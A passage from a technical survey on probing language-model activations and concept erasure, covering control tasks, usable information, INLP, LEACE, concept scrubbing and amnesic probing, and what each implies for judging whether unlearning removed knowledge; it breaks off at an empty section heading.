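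Pimentel and colleagues therefore measure how much an activation adds to a simpler baseline. They define a control function c, which replaces the activation with something less informative, and calculate the gain:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

In their experiments, R is an activation from the language model multilingual BERT, and c(R) is a fixed vector for the word alone. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. For part-of-speech tags, BERT's gain over fastText word vectors was positive in only five of eleven languages and was largest in Korean, at 8.8%. For the grammatical relation between two words, the gain was positive in every language but never more than about 12%. Most of the information the probes extracted from BERT was therefore also available from the word without its sentence.

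In the other six languages the estimated gain was slightly negative, although the true gain cannot be negative. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data. Each term in the gain is estimated from a lower bound, and the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on the true difference. The same problem affects comparisons between an original model and an unlearned one. If a probe's score drops by half, the information may have dropped by a different amount or not at all.

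### Usable information

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction by rearranging the same equation:

H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

A probe's cross-entropy can be low because the activations hold a lot of information about the label or because the probe fits well, the two possibilities Hewitt and Liang had in mind. This doesn't refute Pimentel and colleagues for a single set of activations, since no probe can push the cross-entropy below H(T) − I(T; R). A low enough cross-entropy on new data therefore means that the activations contain information about the label.

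Zhu and Rudzicz's point matters more when a researcher compares two models. If the mutual information is the same in both, as Pimentel and colleagues' theorem implies, the whole difference in cross-entropy comes from the last term. Comparing probes before and after unlearning then measures only how easily a probe of that kind can extract the answer. Pimentel and colleagues recommend that researchers study "ease of extraction" rather than the amount of information, though they do not define it. They mention 2020 work by Xu and colleagues as a possible exception.

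That work, *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, defines information relative to a family of probes V, such as all linear probes:

I_V(A → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | A)

H_V(Z | A) is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family V can reach when given the activation A, and H_V(Z) is the lowest it can reach without A. If V contains every possible function, the difference H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | A) is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, A can contain information about Z that no probe in V can use.

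In the earlier example of the matching signs, the usable information is one bit for a family of small MLPs and zero for linear probes. If the next layer adds a third entry, the product of the two signs, a linear probe can read the label from it. The usable information for linear probes then rises to one bit, while the mutual information stays at one bit. Processing can therefore create usable information, which the data-processing inequality rules out for mutual information. Usable information also fits the ordinary idea of knowledge better than mutual information does, since only a model that has learned some virology is likely to turn a question about a virus into an activation from which a simple probe can extract the answer.

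The answer now depends on the choice of V, and a poor choice makes the question trivial again. The definition uses the best probe in the family, regardless of how anyone would find it. A large family will contain a probe that already stores the answer to every question in a fixed list and uses the activation only to recognise which question it is. Relative to that family, even a model that never learned the subject has high usable information about the answers. For example, a 1,000-unit MLP can extract over 90% of Hewitt and Liang's random tags from ELMo. Usable information therefore addresses their original worry only if the probes in V are too small to store the answers or have too little training data to learn them.

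### How well control tasks measure the probe

Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe can learn a control task. That is true of the rule linking words to random tags, but the probe still needs the activation to identify the word. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) showed how much this matters. It compared a linear probe and an MLP with a method that trains no separate classifier and instead learns a short prefix of artificial tokens that makes GPT-2, an early language model, output the part of speech. It then repeated the test on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

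| Method | Trained model, real tags (%) | Trained model, random tags (%) | Random weights, real tags (%) | Random weights, random tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it would be the same on the trained network and on the copy with random weights. It was lower on the random copy for all three methods, and for prompting it fell from 74% to 8%. The two usual checks on a probe also led to opposite conclusions about prompting. It had the lowest selectivity on the trained model, which suggests that it learns the most by itself. But on the network with random weights, it barely beat always choosing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least.

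Li, Cotterell and Sachan accept the second conclusion, but the evidence for it is less clear than it looks. Prompting relies on the network to perform the task, which a network with random weights may be unable to do. Their criticism of control tasks does not depend on this evidence. Control accuracy depends on both the probe and the activations, so it may fall after unlearning simply because the activations have become noisier. If real accuracy drops from 90% to 75% and control accuracy from 70% to 40%, selectivity rises from 20 to 35 percentage points, although the probe has become worse at both tasks. Anyone reporting selectivity for an unlearned model should therefore also report both accuracies.

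Another criticism is that the choice between control tasks and control functions hardly matters. Zhu and Rudzicz derive each method's error as an estimate of mutual information. Apart from constant terms, each error is the probe's misfit on the real task minus its misfit on the control. Belinkov accepts the two methods as almost equivalent. However, the derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. In Hewitt and Liang's design, the label depends on the word and the activation identifies the word, so probes could predict the random labels better than by guessing.

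The experimental support is also weak. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with more than 10,000 settings in English, French and Spanish, and ranked the settings by selectivity and by gain. The correlations between the two rankings were only 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14. They describe this as high agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within a single method gave similarly low correlations. These results more naturally suggest that the rankings depend heavily on the measure and that the two controls aren't interchangeable.

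The hardest problem in applying control tasks to unlearning is that they need something that recurs. A probe can learn random tags for words because the same words appear in training and testing. Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. A multiple-choice question about biology normally appears only once. If a researcher gives each question a random answer, the probe learns nothing that helps with new questions, so control accuracy will be about 25% and selectivity will be accuracy above guessing. With image classes, assigning a random label to each image makes the control impossible to learn, while assigning one to each class only renames the classes, so the control is exactly as easy as the real task.

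### An object-colour probe that failed its control

A control can still expose other faults in a probing experiment, as Nadaf (2026) found in *Steerable but Not Decodable*. Nadaf studied function vectors, which make a language model perform a task, such as naming an object's colour, when added to its activations. In 10 of 72 combinations of model and task, the vectors worked even though the logit lens could not find the right answer in any layer of the unmodified model. To check whether the answer was encoded nonlinearly, Nadaf trained MLP probes with 1,024 hidden units and one output per vocabulary token.

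Nadaf trained each probe on 80% of a task's inputs and tested it on the other 20%, so no test object appeared in the training data. A prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the probe's ten highest-scoring ones. As a control, Nadaf trained an identical probe on the same activations after assigning each object a random colour. A probe counted as successful if it scored at least 0.10 and beat its control by at least 0.05.

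On Llama-3.1-8B, the colour probe scored 0.824 with the real colours and 0.882 with random ones, so Nadaf discarded a result that would otherwise have looked like a clear success. The same happened on the other five models, where the real scores were between 0.87 and 0.88 and the controls between 0.93 and 0.99. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe can ignore the object, put the common colours in its top ten and be right nearly every time. Memorising the objects would not have helped, because the test objects were new. The control showed that the scoring rule was too lenient for so few labels.

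The experiment doesn't establish Nadaf's further conclusion that none of the decoders tried can recover an object's colour from these activations. When a probe can score close to the maximum without using the object, a probe that does use it has almost no room to do better, so testing only the probe's first choice would be more informative. The test set also contained only about 17 of the 85 objects, so the gap between 0.824 and 0.882 amounts to one object. On three of the six models, the logit lens ranked the right colour in its top ten for between 39% and 73% of objects. This result is ambiguous too, since a model that gives colour words in general a high probability might rank several colours highly.

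Other tasks gave more convincing results. On the task of naming a word's first letter, a probe on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.912 with the real labels and 0.346 with random ones, although the logit lens scored only 0.081. Such a large lead over random labels is hard to explain by the scoring rule or the probe's capacity, and Hewitt and Liang's approach can support this kind of result. In all, five of the ten puzzling cases passed the test.

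### What each side would ask of a probe on an unlearned model

Hewitt and Liang's approach would require a control in which items recur, which the TOFU forget set allows because it has 20 questions about each author. A researcher could pair up the authors, swap all the answers within each pair, and train the same probe on the swapped answers. If the probe then gave the swapped answers to held-out questions, it must have inferred an author's supposed details from the training questions about that author. Only accuracy on the real answers above this level would be evidence that the model had kept the facts. The researcher would also look for the smallest probe that still works, and would run the control on the original model as well, because of the objection from Li, Cotterell and Sachan.

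Voita and Titov's method would compare code lengths for the original model, the unlearned model and a retrained reference model, using the same questions in the same blocks. If encoding the answers takes about as few bits with the unlearned model as with the original, the unlearned model's activations still represent the answers in an equally simple form. If it takes as many bits as with the retrained model, the probe is probably learning the answers from its own training data.

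Pimentel and colleagues would ask for the strongest probe anyone can train, and would not accept a linear probe's failure as evidence that the information is gone. They would also find a probe's success unsurprising, because the activations were bound to hold the information. Either result is meaningful only if the developer specifies the family of probes and the training data in advance. For hazardous knowledge, a sensible choice would be the probes and data that an attacker could realistically assemble. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained their generative probe on 80% of the forgotten answers, which corresponds to an attacker who already has most of the knowledge the developer was trying to remove.

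## The view that blocking every linear probe is a meaningful standard

A probe's failure is easier to interpret if it comes with a proof that a whole family of probes must fail. *LEACE*, by Belrose and colleagues, gives such a proof for linear probes. People who accept this standard know that a nonlinear probe may still succeed, but they argue that nobody can prove as much about stronger probes and that networks represent and process much of their information linearly.

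### The case for linear probes

Attempts to block stronger probes have a poor record. In adversarial training, a network learns its task while a second classifier tries to predict the unwanted attribute from its activations, and the network is penalised when that classifier succeeds. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) found that a new classifier of the same design could often still extract the attribute, according to *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020). Other researchers have tried to block particular families of nonlinear probes, but Belrose and colleagues report that an edit fitted to one family generalises poorly to others. They conjecture that no feasible edit can stop every nonlinear probe and leave the rest of the activation intact unless the engineer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in encrypted form, and an engineer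 who couldn't decode it would struggle to remove it without removing other information.

Even a provable standard would be useless if networks stored little in linear form. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) supports linear erasure by citing the linear subspace hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept along one or a few directions in activation space. Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech results fit this hypothesis, since their linear probe did almost exactly as well as their MLPs. But a network can store the same concept in both linear and nonlinear form, so a linear probe's success doesn't show that removing the linear form would erase the concept completely.

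Another argument is that the network's own layers start with a linear step. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on how language models compute, describes attention layers and MLPs as applying a linear projection to their input. (Most models first rescale the activation, a nonlinear step, so Belrose and colleagues apply their edit after the rescaling.) After a successful erasure, each output of this projection has the same average for every value of the concept. The argument's weakness is that an MLP then applies a nonlinear function to these outputs, which is enough to compute, for example, whether two numbers have the same sign.

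Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, found a similar problem in the output layer. Earlier work had assumed that a linear classifier trained on erased activations cannot use the erased concept. Ravfogel et al. proved this for classifiers with two possible answers, provided the probes can output only two probability values, but it can fail when there are more answers. In the earlier example of the matching signs, a linear probe learns nothing about the label, but a four-way linear classifier can identify which of the four combinations of signs an activation has, and that combination determines the label.

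Belrose and colleagues acknowledge this result and note that stacking one classifier on another's output is not a linear setup. They are correct, but the result still matters for anyone who erases a concept to keep it out of a model's decisions. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so the proof for classifiers with two possible answers doesn't cover it.

### Iterative nullspace projection

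Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the best-known predecessor of LEACE. An engineer first trains a linear classifier to predict the concept. The classifier relies on the direction of its weight vector, so she subtracts each activation's component along that vector, and the classifier then gives every input the same score. A new classifier can usually predict the concept from another direction, so she repeats both steps until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

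"Null It Out" tested iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and removes the direction it uses, on GloVe vectors for the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly before erasure and scored 49.3% after 35 rounds, but an MLP still reached 85.0%. Learning the directions from data worked better than choosing them by hand. Ten rounds brought the linear classifier down to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", left it at 80.7%.

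INLP has no mathematical condition for success, so its user knows only that the last classifier trained has failed. It also removes a lot from the activations. To erase gender from BERT's activations on short biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers, and accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Belrose and colleagues later used INLP to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from a version of BERT whose activations have 768 entries. Twenty rounds removed 360 dimensions, but a probe could still predict the tags more accurately than always guessing the most common one. LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions for the same task.

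INLP takes so many rounds because each round removes a classifier's weight vector, which usually points in a different direction from the difference between the class averages. The classifier also adjusts for correlations between features, so removing its weight vector leaves part of that difference. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed projecting out the difference itself. On the gender data, one such projection guarded the concept about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less. Most of INLP's other effects appeared only after it had achieved linear guarding, so they probably came from the extra projections.

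### Why equal averages defeat every linear probe

Belrose and colleagues explain why a single projection can be enough. Let x be an activation and z its label, and let a linear probe compute one score per label, b + Mx. Linear guardedness means that no choice of b and M gives a lower expected loss than the best constant scores, for any convex loss function. (A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses. The usual training losses, such as cross-entropy and squared error, are convex.) Belrose and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to each of two simpler conditions:

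- The average activation is the same for every label: E[x | z = j] = E[x] for all j.
- Every feature of the activation has zero covariance with every label: Cov(xᵢ, zⱼ) = 0, where zⱼ is 1 if the label is j and 0 otherwise.

The two conditions are equivalent to each other because

Cov(xᵢ, zⱼ) = P(z = j) · (E[xᵢ | z = j] − E[xᵢ])

and P(z = j) is positive for every label that occurs.

Equal class averages imply guardedness. Replacing a linear probe's scores within each class by their average can't raise the expected loss, because the loss is convex. The average score for class j is b + M·E[x | z = j], which is the same vector for every class if the class averages of x are equal. A constant prediction therefore does at least as well as any linear probe.

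The converse uses cross-entropy. If no linear probe beats the best constant, then M = 0 must be optimal, with b set so that the predicted probability of each label is its frequency P(z = j). At an optimum, a small change in M can't reduce the loss, so the gradient with respect to each row of M is zero:

P(z = j) · (E[x] − E[x | z = j]) = 0

This again makes the class averages equal. If they differed, training would lower the loss by putting a small weight along the difference.

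An engineer can therefore check linear guardedness by comparing the average activation of each class, without training a probe. One reason to use linear guardedness in fairness work is that when these averages are equal, any linear score computed from the activation has the same average in every group.

### The LEACE edit and why it is the smallest

An affine edit has the form r(x) = Rx + s, where R is a matrix and s a constant vector. The covariance between the edited activation and the concept is R times the original covariance, so the edit achieves linear guardedness exactly when this product is zero. For a two-valued concept, the original covariance is a single vector σ, with one entry per feature, and R has to remove only that direction. The condition doesn't restrict what R does to other directions, so LEACE chooses the edit that meets it while changing the activations as little as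 possible on average.

The edit has three steps. Whitening rescales and mixes the features so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. An orthogonal projection then removes the whitened directions that covary with the concept, and the last step reverses the whitening. With μ for the average activation, W for the whitening matrix, W⁺ for its (pseudo)inverse and P for the projection onto the concept directions, the result is

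r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

If the concept has two values and Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations, is invertible, this becomes

r(x) = x − σσᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ)

The whitened coordinates also show why no other edit of this form makes a smaller mean squared change. For a two-valued concept, we can rotate them so that only the first, u₁, covaries with the concept. Each centred feature is a weighted sum xᵢ = aᵢ₁u₁ + aᵢ₂u₂ + …, and the edited feature is another weighted sum, with weights bᵢ₁, bᵢ₂ and so on. The coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the mean squared change in the feature is

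(aᵢ₁ − bᵢ₁)² + (aᵢ₂ − bᵢ₂)² + …

Guardedness requires bᵢ₁ = 0 but doesn't constrain the other weights. LEACE leaves those weights unchanged, which makes every other term zero. Because this holds for each feature separately, LEACE remains optimal even if some features count for more than others.

For example, consider two centred features with variance 1 and covariance 0.5, where only x₁ covaries with the concept. One set of whitened coordinates is u₁ = (x₁ − 0.5x₂)/√0.75 and u₂ = x₂. They are uncorrelated, each has variance 1, and only u₁ covaries with the concept. Since x₁ = √0.75·u₁ + 0.5u₂, deleting u₁ maps (x₁, x₂) to (0.5x₂, x₂). The edited first feature is the best linear prediction of x₁ from x₂, so the edit removes only the part of x₁ that cannot be predicted linearly from x₂. The table compares this with two other ways of erasing the concept.

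| Method | Edited activation | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | (0.5x₂, x₂) | 0.75 |
| Set x₁ to zero (project out the difference in averages) | (0, x₂) | 1 |
| INLP with a least-squares probe, two rounds | (0, 0) | 2 |

INLP does worst because the least-squares probe weights the two features in the ratio 1 to −0.5. Projecting out that direction leaves a covariance vector with the concept that is about 45% as long as the original. The second round then deletes the only remaining dimension, although x₂ originally had no covariance with the concept.

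A small edit isn't always an advantage. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections remove the same directions, a linear classifier refitted afterwards without regularisation makes the same predictions with either. In the example, (0.5x₂, x₂) and (0, x₂) hold the same information, so a refitted classifier can adjust for the difference. The size of the edit matters more when the later layers stay frozen, as they usually do in a language model, because those layers were trained on unedited activations. The same projection also appears in research on steering, which changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations along a chosen direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a concept by steering is the special case of LEACE in which the activations are already centred and whitened.

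Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations for the biographies, then tested a linear classifier that predicts profession, both frozen and refitted. The frozen classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting it on the erased activations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. Linear guardedness equalises average scores over the whole dataset, which does not guarantee equal accuracy within each profession.

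### Concept scrubbing at every layer

A concept erased at one layer may become linearly decodable again in later layers. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) describes using LEACE to erase a measure of spatial extent at one point in a network. Within one attention sub-layer of the edit, a linear probe could decode the property almost as well as without the erasure. The remaining activations must have held enough information for the network to reconstruct the property in linear form.

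Concept scrubbing, which Belrose and colleagues introduced along with LEACE, applies the edit at every layer. An engineer runs labelled text through the model to the first layer, fits an edit there, passes the edited activations to the next layer, and continues this way to the last layer. Each edit changes all later activations, so edits fitted separately on the original model might leave part of the concept in place. According to Belrose and colleagues, INLP does too much damage to be used for concept scrubbing, and applying it at several layers reduces a model's output to gibberish.

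They scrubbed part of speech from seven language models, using tags from a standard language-processing tool. They fitted the edits on about 4.2 million tokens and measured the loss on another 4.2 million. As a control, they removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions at each layer, drawing a new one for each batch. They also compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which projects out the same covariance directions without whitening. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. Its last row is the loss from predicting tokens by their frequency alone.

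| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random subspace | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

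Removing random directions barely changed the loss, while scrubbing part of speech more than doubled it in every model. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

The damage is too large to attribute to part of speech alone. After LEACE scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models predicted text worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only its knowledge of parts of speech should still be able to use a word's topic and its neighbours, so the edits must have disrupted other things. The random-subspace control doesn't rule this out, because it matches the number of dimensions removed but not the size of the change. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random subspace of fewer than 20 holds well under 1% of the variance on average, and the part-of-speech directions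 may hold much more.

The difference between LEACE and SAL supports the same conclusion. Both remove all linear information about the same part-of-speech tags on the fitting data, but SAL raised the loss more in every model. Belrose and colleagues infer that SAL does more collateral damage, and that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the importance of part of speech. LEACE may also overestimate it, though by less. Belrose and colleagues say that scrubbing needs to be tested on much narrower concepts, with behavioural checks of whether it changes the model as expected.

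Scrubbing was also unstable in some early runs. LEACE's projection is oblique, so it can lengthen individual activations. In the two-feature example, it maps (0, 1) to (0.5, 1). At certain layers of some models, the activations grew until the output was no longer a valid number. Belrose and colleagues solved this by mixing in some of SAL's projection where necessary. The mixture still guarantees linear guardedness, but it is no longer the smallest edit.

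### What the guarantee covers

LEACE makes the class averages exactly equal on the data the engineer uses to compute them, so a linear probe trained on those data must perform at chance. The theorem guarantees this only for those data, so the probe's failure there is no evidence that the erasure works on other data.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured the difference on photographs of faces, using four image encoders and 85 pairs of attributes. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On the fitting data, linear probes scored exactly 0.5 in every case. On photographs of other people, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the encoder, and MLPs between 0.863 and 0.903. The linear probes probably scored slightly above 0.5 because of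 sampling error in the estimated averages. They also show that, for a strong enough concept, the squared length of the leftover difference between the averages is proportional to the number of entries in the activation divided by the number of fitting examples.

The guarantee also depends on the network staying the same. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) points out that if an encoder keeps training after someone fits the edit, it can move the private information into directions that the edit doesn't remove, so its method refits the edit every five epochs. A developer who fine-tunes a language model after erasing a concept would also have to refit the edit.

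Even on the fitting data, "every linear probe" means every linear probe judged by a convex loss, which excludes accuracy and AUROC. Suppose one feature is always 0 for "no" and, for "yes", is 1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise. The feature averages 0 for both labels, so a probe trained with cross-entropy or squared error gives it no weight. But a rule that answers "yes" whenever the feature exceeds 0.5 is right 95% of the time if the two labels are equally common. He and colleagues make the same point about AUROC. Training a linear probe to its optimum in the usual way won't produce such a rule, but someone looking for one might find it.

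LEACE also erases only the label the engineer supplies, and only on average over the whole dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues warned that INLP can guard gender across a dataset as a whole while leaving it predictable among the nurses in it, and the same is true of LEACE. LEACE isn't guaranteed to preserve other information either. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) explains that this loss follows from geometry and doesn't violate the guarantee. If the directions for two features have a cosine of 0.8, an orthogonal projection that removes one leaves only 36% of the squared length of the other.

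The standard requires a label, so it is hard to apply to hazardous knowledge, which has no single variable to erase. RMU also has no proof of linear guardedness. Li and colleagues' linear probes could have succeeded after RMU, so their failure is evidence, unlike a failure on LEACE's fitting data, which the theorem guarantees. But it is evidence only about the probes they trained, while the theorem covers every linear probe with a convex loss.

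## The view that use by the model matters more than decodability

A probe may easily decode information that the model doesn't use. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the edited model's last activation still held the right answer, but its output was the same for every question. On this view, the edit achieved what matters, because the answer no longer affects what the model does. Someone who equates removal with failed decoding would say that the edit removed nothing.

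Belinkov argues that probing experiments use the model's activations but leave out its original task. A probe's accuracy therefore shows that the activations correlate with a property, but not whether the property affects the model's predictions. An engineer who wants a hiring classifier to stop relying on gender cares about its decisions, which a probe doesn't test.

### Probing for a property that is useless in training

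Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data in which a chosen property could not help with the task, then checked whether probes could still decode it. The networks had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. MultiNLI, a standard dataset for this task, has 392,702 training pairs. Ravichander and colleagues kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a network choose among the three answers. They built similar sets in which every subject, or every direct object, was singular. For comparison, they trained the same networks on ordinary MultiNLI samples of the same size.

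They then trained a small MLP probe to predict tense or number in other sentences, where both values were equally common, so always guessing the same label would score 50%. The words that carried the label in the probe's training sentences did not appear in its test sentences, so memorising the tense of particular verbs would not have helped. The table gives the probe's accuracy for one of the four network designs, a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence.

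| Property | Pretrained word vectors, ordinary data (%) | Pretrained word vectors, property constant (%) | Random initial vectors, ordinary data (%) | Random initial vectors, property constant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

With pretrained word vectors, holding a property constant lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 2.6 points in any of the four designs. Much of the information came from the word vectors, which had been trained on a different task. Networks that started from random vectors still encoded tense and number to some extent.

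Tense may have been of little use in the ordinary data too, so the near-equal scores don't show that usefulness has no effect on decodability. The rules that selected the pairs also agreed with the probing dataset's labels only 88% to 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. Ravichander and colleagues avoided both problems with an artificial task. A network read two strings of a's and b's and judged whether they began with the same letter. In one version, half the strings also had a "c" at a random position, which was unrelated to the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, although less accurately when the network's activations had fewer entries.

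A network can encode a property merely as a by-product of processing its input. After unlearning, a probe might succeed by decoding such a by-product, which the model never used to answer questions. Decodability is still relevant to use, though. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which properties with shorter description lengths were more likely to guide a model's predictions.

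### Amnesic probing

A more direct test is to remove a property and measure how the model's predictions change. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove a property from BERT's last activation, passed the edited activation to the word-prediction layer, and counted how often BERT still predicted the right word. Any large edit could lower this accuracy, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They counted a property as used by BERT only if removing it lowered accuracy more than removing the random directions did.

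In the experiment below, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was about 94%. The last column gives results for a second control, described below.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word accuracy, property removed (%) | Word accuracy, random directions removed (%) | Word accuracy, label given back (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
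| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer are the clearest case of decodable information that the model does not use. Probes identified them with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the most common label, yet removing them slightly improved word prediction. The result was different in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted, removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers made prediction somewhat worse. BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries before the last layer, so the last-layer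 result does not show that the model never uses them.

Elazar and colleagues also report that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction (a rank correlation of 0.085, p = 0.871). The evidence for this is weak, because with only six properties the correlation would have to be about 0.9 to reach significance. Ranking the properties by importance also gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed, from 738 for grammatical dependency to 22 for the end of a phrase. If we instead measure importance as the damage beyond what the random removal causes, the correlation with probe accuracy rises to about 0.58, which is still not significant. The phrase-boundary results show that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses a property, but the experiment can't show that accuracy and use are unrelated.

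The main objection to amnesic probing is that INLP may also delete other information that correlates with the property. Removing random directions doesn't control for this, because those directions have no special relation to the property. To test for this, Elazar and colleagues attached a learned vector encoding the property's true value to each edited activation and retrained the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovered, losing the property was enough to explain the original drop.

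Full recovery would mean an accuracy of 97% to 98%, rather than the original 94%, because adding the label and retraining without removing anything raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points. Accuracy rose above 94% for most properties. The 12 part-of-speech tags and the phrase boundaries came close to full recovery, but the 45 tags fell about 5 points short and grammatical dependency fell more than 20 points short. For dependency, INLP had removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing as many random directions did nearly as much harm, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether BERT uses dependency. Elazar and colleagues also acknowledge that, even where accuracy recovers, the edit may have removed unrelated information that the model doesn't need once it has the label.

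Later work supports the objection. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the experiment with two other methods, mean projection and LEACE. All three methods sharply reduced probe accuracy on the target property, but INLP changed the model much more than the other two. The drops in the table therefore probably overstate how much BERT relies on each property.

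*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a general trade-off in which a more powerful edit may remove a property more completely but may also do more damage to everything else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes measuring both effects with separately trained probes. A test of whether the model uses a property therefore still needs probes to check that the edit removed it. If the edit removes only the linear form and the model's behaviour doesn't change, the model may never have used the property, or it may be using a nonlinear form that survived. The second possibility is more serious when the edit is at an early layer, because many nonlinear layers follow it.

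### Information that later training connects to the output

Even a perfect test of use would describe only the model's present weights. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a model that encoded information early in training and expressed it only later. They studied Pythia-6.9B, an open language model whose developers released copies saved throughout training. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". They call the subject's number (singular or plural) "available" if a linear probe can decode it from the last activation, and "natively expressed" if the model's own output layer gives the correct verb the higher probability.

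At step 512 of 143,000, the probe was right on 93% of the prompts, while the output layer was at 50%, which is chance. Output layers taken from other points in training did no better on the same activations. By step 2,000 both the probe and the model's own output layer were at 100%. (The lead was short, since the output had already begun to improve by step 1,000, the next copy they tested.)

At step 512, the model chose verbs no better than chance, so removing subject number could not have lowered its accuracy, and an amnesic test of verb choice would have shown no use of number. Fewer than 1,500 steps later, the model chose the right verb every time. But those steps covered about 3 billion tokens of text, much of it with examples of subject–verb agreement. The model might have learned the rule just as quickly if its activations had not already encoded number.

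A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the output layer was part of the delay. He, Shen and colleagues trained models with 31 million parameters and varied how fast the output layer alone could learn. The property they probed for was how common the next token is. The early gap between the probe and the model's own predictions was larger when the output layer learned more slowly. The gap closed by step 1,024 at the normal and faster rates, and by step 2,048 at a quarter of the normal rate. They trained only one model at each rate, and changing the rate also changed the hidden activations, so the output layer may not explain the whole gap.

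Even at the end of training, Pythia-6.9B's outputs did not reflect all the information that a probe could decode. After "The author that admires the senators", for example, the next verb should be singular. The model chose correctly between the two verb forms in 75% of such cases, while a probe was right every time. However, a probe on the untrained network already scored 73%, so the model had not learned all of this information during training.

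Information that a model doesn't use may still be harmful, though further training on ordinary text won't necessarily connect it to the output. It can do little harm if an engineer keeps a classifier's weights fixed and its activations private, but people who fine-tune the model or build new classifiers on its activations may start to use it. Ravichander and colleagues defend probes on related grounds, as useful for learning what the activations offer to a later task.

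### Activation patching and the Unlearning Depth Score

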